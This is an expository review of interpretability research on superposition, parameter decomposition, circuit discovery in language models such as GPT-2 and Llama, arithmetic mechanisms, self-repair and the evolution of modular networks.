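In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how very small networks store more features than they have neurons. In the simplest case, two neurons store three features, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1 in the plane of the two activations, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The network stores the features by adding up the arrows of those that are on, and it reads a feature by measuring how far the total extends along that feature's arrow.

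The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so an active feature adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 1/2 from each of the others. The usual activation function then sets negative readings to zero.

| Features on | Readings of A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, its reading is correct. When two are on, they interfere, and each reading drops to half its correct value. If each feature is on in 1 per cent of examples, independently of the others, only about 1 in 100 of the examples with any feature on have two or more on. Giving each neuron its own feature would avoid interference but lose the third feature. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

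### From storing to computing

Computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them, because the network also has to put each result where later layers can use it. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for many problems, computing *m* features takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons and *m* log *m* parameters. If we ignore constant factors, computing a million features takes at least about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters, whereas about 20 neurons could be enough to store them.

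*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a 2025 post, describes how to pack *T* small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Each circuit has *d* neurons per layer, and the large network has *D*, far fewer than the *Td* that separate copies would need. At most *z* circuits are active on any input. The method copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and reads its value as the average of the copies. It assigns the copies so that neurons from two different circuits never share more than one neuron of the large network. With six copies, another active circuit can therefore shift a reading by at most a sixth of its own value.

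Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of circuits that fit is about

*T* ≈ *D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

A network with 1,000 neurons per layer could hold 2,500 circuits of ten neurons per layer if no more than two circuits are active at once. If the circuits couldn't share neurons, it would have room for only 100. Between two consecutive layers, the 2,500 circuits have 250,000 weights in total, and the large network has a million. Superposition lets a network have more circuits than neurons, but the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network has.

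The main source of error is the circuits that should be idle. An active circuit leaks slightly into idle ones that share its neurons. The idle circuits' weights are still in the network, so these circuits process the leaked signal, and some of the result returns to the active circuit as noise in the next layer. An earlier version of the construction miscalculated this noise, and its errors grew too much over several layers. The corrected version requires each idle circuit to suppress small disturbances, for example by having a threshold that a weak signal doesn't reach.

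In a follow-up to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the same researchers tested the idea by setting the weights of such a network by hand. They packed 557 circuits, each with four neurons per layer, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit repeatedly rotated a pair of numbers by its own angle. The average circuit beat a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was active. After that, noise switched on idle neurons, which produced more noise. Without sharing neurons, 250 circuits would have fitted, so superposition roughly doubled the number. The formula gives 62,500 circuits when only one is active, but it leaves out constants, and the test network had no active error correction.

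These results made the researchers doubt that language models contain huge numbers of independent circuits. They speculate that a model like GPT-2 may not have many more circuits than neurons, and that facts with the same answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, share neurons. If so, superposition would matter less and reuse would matter more.

### What training finds

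Hand-built networks show that circuits in superposition are possible, but not that gradient descent produces them. The first apparent example from training was a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions. It had to replace negative values with zero in each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero on any example. Its average squared error was about 0.06, lower than the 0.083 that a network would get by handling half the inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest.

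*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an accident in the set-up. A connection that carried the inputs around the neurons also mixed small amounts of other inputs into each target, and the network had learned to use this mixing. Without it, the network did no better than a simple solution that handles half the inputs. When the researchers removed the mixing partway through training, the error immediately rose to at least the level of that simple solution.

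A 2026 follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the connection and changed the loss. Under squared error, being wrong by 1 on one output adds as much to the loss as being wrong by 0.5 on four. Under a fourth-power loss, the single large error adds four times as much as the four small ones combined. With this loss, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. It used a different combination of five to seven neurons for each input, and each neuron served several inputs. Every exponent tested above 2 gave the same kind of solution, whereas squared error gave a network that handled only half the inputs. The task and the number of neurons were the same, so whether superposition appeared depended on the loss.

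Training doesn't always produce small circuits, either. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to report, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were on. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, one positive and one negative. For any pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. The table shows a simplified version in which every neuron starts at 0.05, gains 0.1 for each input that is on and has a positive weight, and loses 0.25 for each that is on and has a negative weight. Negative totals are set to zero.

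| Inputs on | + + | + − | − + | − − | Outer groups minus inner groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column is above zero only when both inputs are on. The other 98 inputs add noise, which mostly averages out over many neurons. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers, so the network reuses its neurons as heavily as possible but has no small circuit for any pair. Newgas found this dense solution even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

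*Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts the opposite, that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons. That prediction concerns networks with several layers, where noise from idle circuits can build up. The network that checked pairs had only one layer of neurons, so it didn't have this problem. These toy models don't show which pattern is more common in a large language model.

### Splitting the weights into parts

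In the hand-built construction, each weight matrix is a sum of pieces, one per circuit. Someone who knew the pieces could delete a circuit by subtracting its piece from each matrix, even though no neuron belongs to that circuit alone. Researchers use parameter decomposition to try to find such pieces in the weights of a trained network.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first of the recent methods, appeared in early 2025 and worked only on very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) handled slightly larger ones and was better at recovering mechanisms that researchers already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed it into adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Their method looks for parts that meet four conditions:

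1. The parts add up to the original weights. Each part reads one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. A separate remainder covers any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. Each input needs few parts. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss penalises high values.
3. The unneeded parts can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. The stochastic method tests random combinations. VPD also uses gradient descent in reverse to search for the most damaging ones.
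4. Each part is simple. Reading and writing a single direction already limits it, and a further penalty discourages parts that many inputs need, since such a part may combine several unrelated jobs.

The third condition matters when parts cancel each other out. In the price-tag example, removing the reader's and the adder's errors together leaves every total unchanged, but removing only one makes the totals wrong. A method that removed all supposedly unneeded parts at once could miss both errors, whereas VPD must count them as necessary.

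The second condition makes the result depend on the data as well as the weights. Take a matrix that passes two numbers, *a* and *b*, through unchanged. It can be split into a part that passes *a* and a part that passes *b*. It can also be split into a part that sends their average to both outputs and a part that adds half their difference to one output and subtracts it from the other. Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If one of the two numbers is usually zero, the first split needs only one part for most inputs, while the second needs two. If the numbers are usually equal or exact opposites, the second split needs fewer parts.

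### From toy models to language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each text position. In the attention layers, parts typically spanned several heads, so studying one head at a time would have split them up. The researchers could also trace chains of parts behind particular predictions and edit one behaviour by hand.

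The parts reproduced the model only roughly. With all of them switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the parts the method judged necessary, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. The third condition held only against weak attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, on a scale where setting all the weight matrices to zero scores 67. A 20-step search for damaging combinations gave a score of 0.8, and a 160-step search gave 25. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the "unneeded" parts clearly can't be removed in every combination.

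The May 2026 announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. An AI judge saw four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 37 per cent of the time on GPT-2 small, but only 20 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent on Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

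Cao and colleagues proposed a method that scored 68, 62 and 57 per cent on the same three matrices. It ties each part to a feature in the model's activations, so that both switch on together, and trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's predictions. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the parts most relevant to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as strongly as deleting random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. VPD also requires that the parts add up to the original weights and that any combination of unneeded parts can be removed. The new method drops both requirements because they had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. Its parts are therefore easier to interpret, but it tests less strictly whether they are separable.

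*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines simplicity differently, as each part connecting only a few inputs to a few outputs. The method finds such parts by approximating a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Unlike weight-sparse training, it works on a finished model. The paper reports that its circuits reproduced the same behaviour with fewer connections than those from rival methods. The table shows each method's progress so far.

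| Method | Largest complete model | Largest model with one matrix split |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters | Qwen-3-8B, with scores near chance |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Qwen-3-8B |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Qwen3.5-27B |

Splitting one matrix is much easier than splitting a whole model, where small errors in every layer add up. To replace all the attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues had to train the nonzero values further on text.

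### Parts in the network or parts in the method

A decomposition that met all four conditions accurately would be good evidence for small circuits. It would show that, for each input, all but a small share of the weights can be removed without harm. This is a limited kind of separability, because it covers removing a part only on inputs that don't need it. Changing a part permanently could still disrupt other parts that had adapted to it.

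But the methods favor small, simple parts, so they will return the smallest and simplest ones they can in any network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some modularity, because otherwise there would be nothing to separate. Yan and colleagues also have a version that uses only the weights, with no data, and it can produce a list of sparse parts for any matrix, including a random one, with more or less error. The evidence that the parts are real is therefore how little accuracy the network loses compared with a suitable control, such as the shuffled weights Filan and colleagues used in their clustering experiments.

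Even an accurate decomposition may not be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a general problem in interpretability, where several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. A partial check is to decompose a network whose solution is already known. The researcher who trained the 100-input network with fourth-power loss plans to use it for this check, since a decomposition should recover the combinations of five to seven neurons.

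A method's failure to find readable parts is just as hard to interpret. VPD's parts in Qwen-3-8B were close to unreadable, but a different method found readable ones in the same matrix, so VPD's result isn't evidence that the matrix has no such parts. A method that looks for parts used on only some inputs can also miss circuits. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter expected VPD to have trouble separating circuits that are active at every position, or always active together. And in a network like the one that checked pairs of inputs, each answer follows a simple rule, but no small set of neurons computes it.

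## What circuit analysis finds in language models

Circuit analysis starts from a single behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and looks for the components that produce it, whereas parameter decomposition tries to split a whole network into parts. If a small circuit produces a behaviour in a language model, researchers should be able to disable nearly everything else in the model and still see that behaviour.

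### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers first describe the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feedforward layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. An edge connects two nodes when the earlier one's output is part of the later one's input. The researchers then write many prompts that require the behaviour they are studying, and pair each with a counterfactual, a very similar prompt with a different answer.

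To test a component, they run the model on the original prompt but replace that component's output with its output on the counterfactual. If the model's answer shifts, the component matters. After testing every component, they keep the ones with the largest effects, replace all the others at once and check how much of the behaviour remains. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines this faithfulness as

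faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual's answer, and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole model and −4 for "nothing". A circuit with *m* = 3.2 then has a faithfulness of (3.2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.9. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer.

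The replaced components still supply whatever the two prompts have in common. If the prompts differ only in a name, the components that handle grammar keep working but aren't counted as part of the circuit. A circuit in this sense is the part of the network that determines which of two answers the model gives, and the model may need much more of the network to produce either answer.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

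The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It gives the right name, Mary, a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The circuit works in three main steps:

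1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on the position of its first appearance.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next heads pay less attention to "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Other heads help with the first step, two work against the right answer, and eight act as backups for the name movers. The circuit has 26 heads, or 18 per cent of the model's 144. But most of them matter at only one position in the sentence. If we count each head separately at each position, the circuit makes up only 1.1 per cent of the total.

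To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they also predicted that repeating both names would cause mistakes. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent.

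The account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues left all the feedforward layers in place, although these contain about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers. Disabling any one of them after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first made the task impossible. So the small set of heads in the circuit depends on a large part of the network outside it.

The circuit also failed a test of completeness. If it includes everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the effects differed by up to 87 per cent of the model's original preference.

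Wang and colleagues use an invented example to explain why faithfulness can't detect this problem. In it, a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only one misses half the mechanism. In GPT-2, a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads was about as faithful as the full one.

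Later studies questioned this score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the measured faithfulness of this circuit depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They can remove whole heads or individual connections, and if they remove only whole heads, the remaining heads keep connections that aren't in the proposed circuit.

The circuit found can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirmed the original account but found subtle differences between the circuits for sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that few studies had checked whether a circuit still works on prompts in a different format from those used to find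 it.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 on prompts that differed from the ones used to find them. A circuit found with a fast approximate method on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those plain sentences. At least with this method, the circuit researchers find depends on details of the prompts that seem unrelated to the task.

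### Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis

A faithfulness of 87 per cent is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claims that researchers make about circuits into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit does the task as well as the whole model.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the output of the rest of the model has no statistical relation to the original output.
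- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To check an edge, they compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random edge that they had added to the circuit themselves.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a written program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand. Besides the indirect-object circuit, these were the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence; the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of computer code; and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year.

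| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (toy model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (toy model) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2) | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2) | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from a real language model failed every test. About 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

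The circuits did better on easier tests. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, though the missing tenth usually includes some important edges. Removing any of the four hand-found circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. For the argument from search cost, this supports a weak version of "small", in which a behaviour depends much more on some parts of the network than on others. It doesn't support the stronger version, in which a self-contained part produces the behaviour on its own.

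### Fewer edges and larger models

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, introduces a method that automates the search. Edge pruning learns a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues did, but the mask covers edges instead of weights and is trained to reproduce the full model's output. During training, each edge has a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its original and counterfactual signals. In the end, each edge either keeps its original signal or carries only the counterfactual one.

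On GPT-2, this method found circuits with less than half as many edges as those found by earlier automatic methods, and they were equally faithful to the full model. It also recovered the circuits of two compiled programs exactly. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to Code Llama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than GPT-2, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". The circuits matched the full model's performance with 0.04 per cent of its edges.

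That is still about 1,550 of 3.88 million edges, enough in principle to involve most of the model's 1,600 attention heads. Each edge connects whole components that may contain millions of weights. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only fragments of the circuit. In one, a head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a later head seems to use this to compute the result. A circuit can therefore be a tiny fraction of a model and still be too large to understand in full.

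*MIB* compares methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once instead of testing each edge separately. The method that performs best on average refines the estimate by taking several steps between the original prompt and the counterfactual. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. A perfect score is zero, and random circuits score about 0.7. The best method scored 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2 and close to zero for arithmetic in Llama, but 0.22 for difficult science questions in Llama.

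These scores depend little on very small circuits. Each range of sizes is weighted by its width, so circuits with more than a tenth of the edges determine 90 per cent of the score. A method would still score about 0.03 if its circuits had zero faithfulness up to 2 per cent of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 5 per cent on.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, the best method scored 0.81 for ranking the true edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on *MIB*, the most effective improvements were combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable.

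### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of what a circuit contains, because people know several ways to do it and researchers have studied it in several models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the feedforward layers produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, it needed only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and late layer.

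Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and neurons that follow other rules can separate those three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types of rule, counting a neuron as following a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule's predictions by more than 60 per cent.

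The researchers then disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could often still answer correctly because several rules support each result. When it made mistakes with no neurons disabled, the relevant rules had raised the right answer's score too little. A shortage of rules wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant rules on average than those it got right.

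This solution fits step 2 of the argument from search cost well, because each rule narrows down the answer a little and so can lower the loss without the others. Across saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, the final rules accumulated gradually. At earlier stages, the rules that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the rules contributed. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method, whereas networks trained only on modular addition often memorise first and switch to a general method later.

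### Addition with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers and together with the line form what they call a helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd.

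GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, adds two numbers *a* and *b* in stages. Attention heads move the helical representations of *a* and *b* to the last position, feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted a fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's complete activations for that number. With 1 per cent of its neurons active and the rest held at their averages, the model still solved 80 per cent of the problems.

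They couldn't isolate the central calculation, though they suspect that the layers combine the helices with the same trigonometric formulas as in modular addition. The helix also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and for some other operations, such as integer division, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations. They accept that a model may use this method alongside others.

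Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found a more compact mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, in the same form as in ordinary addition, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of 12, so it could instead move six places around the circle.

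They showed this by moving activations between tasks. When they inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. When the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

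Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, do the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They form clusters with no neurons in common, each of which handles one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This is among the clearest evidence that a language model reuses a small part across tasks. The clusters may still not be separable, because later layers may need all the periods to identify a number.

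### One algorithm or many rules?

The two papers' descriptions of addition overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 implements a rule about last digits and also responds to one point on the circle with period 10. In GPT-J, the activity of the most important neurons typically repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 2 shows that the sum is odd, and the one with period 5 shows that it is a multiple of 5, so it must end in 5. The circle with period 100 shows only that the sum is somewhere near 95, because neighbouring numbers are too close together on it, as with a single frequency in modular addition. If this circle narrows the sum to between 91 and 99, only 95 fits.

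In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced this kind of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a similar division of labour. One path approximated the sum, another computed its exact last digit, and the model combined the two.

The studies largely agree that a small set of neurons does most of the computation and that each neuron contributes partial information. They differ on whether the neurons belong to a larger scheme. If they do, the circuit has a short description, because someone who knows the periods can predict what most of the neurons will do. If the neurons instead follow unrelated rules, the circuit may have just as few neurons, but describing it requires listing thousands of rules.

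Testing some neurons could help to decide between the two accounts. If a neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 because of the circle with period 100, it should also respond to results between 50 and 80. If it doesn't, the circle can't be the whole explanation. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and their study also covers multiplication and division, for which the trigonometric account is weaker or untested. Both accounts could be right about different operations, or about different neurons in the same model.

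### Attribution graphs

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used attribution graphs, which trace a single answer through a simplified copy of the model. Because the neurons are hard to interpret, researchers train a substitute for the feedforward layers. The substitute has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. The graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt, and includes error nodes for what the substitute fails to reproduce.

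*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on a behaviour that researchers had already explained. Goodfire trained a substitute for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features and used it to study the greater-than task. In Hanna, Liu and Variengien's earlier account, individual neurons compare years, lowering the scores of years before the starting year and raising the scores of later ones.

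The graph for a war that began in 1711 contained features for large numbers, but many of them did not compare those numbers with the starting year. One of the most influential favoured high numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and Goodfire suspects that many similar features cover other ranges. The neuron account has a few units making a general comparison, while the features suggest a collection of narrower rules. Both accounts describe the same behaviour in the same model, and the substitute may have divided up a computation that the model does in one piece.

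The Anthropic researchers also reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour small, readable circuits explain.

### Components that seem to take over

Removing a component can understate its importance if other components make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers in GPT-2, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads copied the name instead. They suspected that this effect, known as self-repair, came from dropout during training, which rewards spare capacity.

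Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that much of this apparent repair involves no change in how the other components work. Some components constantly push against the main signal. When the signal disappears, so does the push against it, so the total changes less than expected.

To test this, they varied a signal gradually instead of just removing it. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They set the signal *λ* in these neurons to 1 for its normal value, 0 for no information about the verdict and −1 for the value that belongs to the opposite verdict. The contribution *E* of another component then followed a straight line:

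*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

A component with an own contribution of 0.5 and *γ* = −1.5 contributes −1 when the signal is normal and +0.5 when the signal is gone. Someone who only removes the signal sees the component switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it. This looks like a backup, but the component has followed the same rule throughout. A true backup would stay at its usual level until the signal had fallen far enough, and then switch on.

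Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the test could reach showed the same linear relationship, and all seven counteracted the signal. The relationship is linear only between −1 and 1. The researchers also chose components whose weights were linked to words for true and false, so negative slopes may be less common elsewhere.

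Either explanation counts against separability. If backups take over, the effect of removing a part understates its importance. If components constantly oppose one another, each is adjusted to the other's normal output, like the price-tag reader and adder whose errors cancel. Deleting one then changes the other's effect on the answer, even if both are small and easy to identify.

### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

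Findings like the bag of heuristics have led some people to view language models in general as something like enormous lookup tables of shallow circuits. A model has perhaps a hundred layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. On this view, the model uses a quick, parallel computation to select the circuits that suit the current text, and superposition lets it store a vast number of them. It solves longer problems by writing down intermediate results and selecting circuits again.

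Supporters think this explains why models often try one strategy after another instead of using what went wrong to make a new plan. Some also conclude that if each circuit is too simple to pursue a goal of its own, developers might be able to make models safer by checking the circuits one by one and removing the harmful ones.

Critics make several replies:

- **Storage:** the weights limit how many circuits fit. One guess is that a model with a trillion weights holds up to a quadrillion circuits, which would be a thousand circuits per weight. In the known constructions for superposition, the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network does, so numbers like this are possible only if the circuits share most of their weights.
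- **Combination:** simple circuits can add up to something that isn't simple. Logic gates are trivial one at a time, but enough of them can run any program. Checking each circuit would therefore not show what they do together, especially in unfamiliar situations.
- **Memory:** a model isn't limited to the words it has written. Attention also gives it access to its internal activations at earlier positions, so a computation can continue from one token to the next with much more information than the token itself contains.

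The circuit studies support part of this view. The arithmetic neurons are shallow and numerous, and even the indirect-object circuit has only a few steps. But Llama's adder doesn't fit well with a table that has a separate entry for each kind of question, since the same 28 neurons serve four tasks and later layers convert the result into a month or a weekday. A supporter could answer that the adder is one entry that many others use. The view would then be compatible with nearly any result, unless it also specified how many circuits there are and how much they share.

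## Training conditions that produce separate parts, and their price

Researchers who wanted networks with separable parts have usually had to add something to training, such as a changing goal, a penalty on connections, noise, or a rule that holds most weights at zero. If the difficulty of searching for large programs were enough to make the parts separable, researchers could train for accuracy alone and then look for the parts.

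### Goals that change but keep their parts

Biologists encountered this problem early, because organisms have distinct organs while simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* gives two reasons: tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually perform better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many mutations connect modules that at least one nearly always increases fitness.

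Kashtan and Alon (2005) proposed that modularity evolves when goals change but keep the same subgoals. In one of their experiments, small networks received input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns counted as objects on the left half, and others on the right. One goal was to report whether both sides had objects, and the other was to report whether either side did. Networks that evolved towards only the first goal were not modular. When the goal switched every few generations, the networks reportedly developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers.

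A network divided like this can switch goals easily. Suppose each module outputs 1 for an object and 0 otherwise, and the final neuron adds the two outputs and compares the total with a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the network detects when both sides contain an object, and with 0.5, it detects when at least one side does, so switching goals requires changing only the threshold. A network that mixes the two sides throughout may have to change many weights.

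The effect is fragile. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. A 2022 attempt to replicate the retina experiment mostly failed. The networks stayed non-modular under a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules, although the replication did not copy the original selection procedure exactly. The networks may have stayed non-modular because repeatedly switching between the same two goals can favour a non-modular network that happens to need few changes for that switch. Using a new combination of the same subgoals each time would remove this advantage.

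### A charge for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that networks could become modular without a change of goal. They ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations on the same retina task under each of two conditions. In one, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

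| Median result, unless stated | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues took networks that already met one goal and switched them to the other. They also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed across the whole range, so selection for performance alone did not favor the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so penalizing connections pushed evolution towards them.

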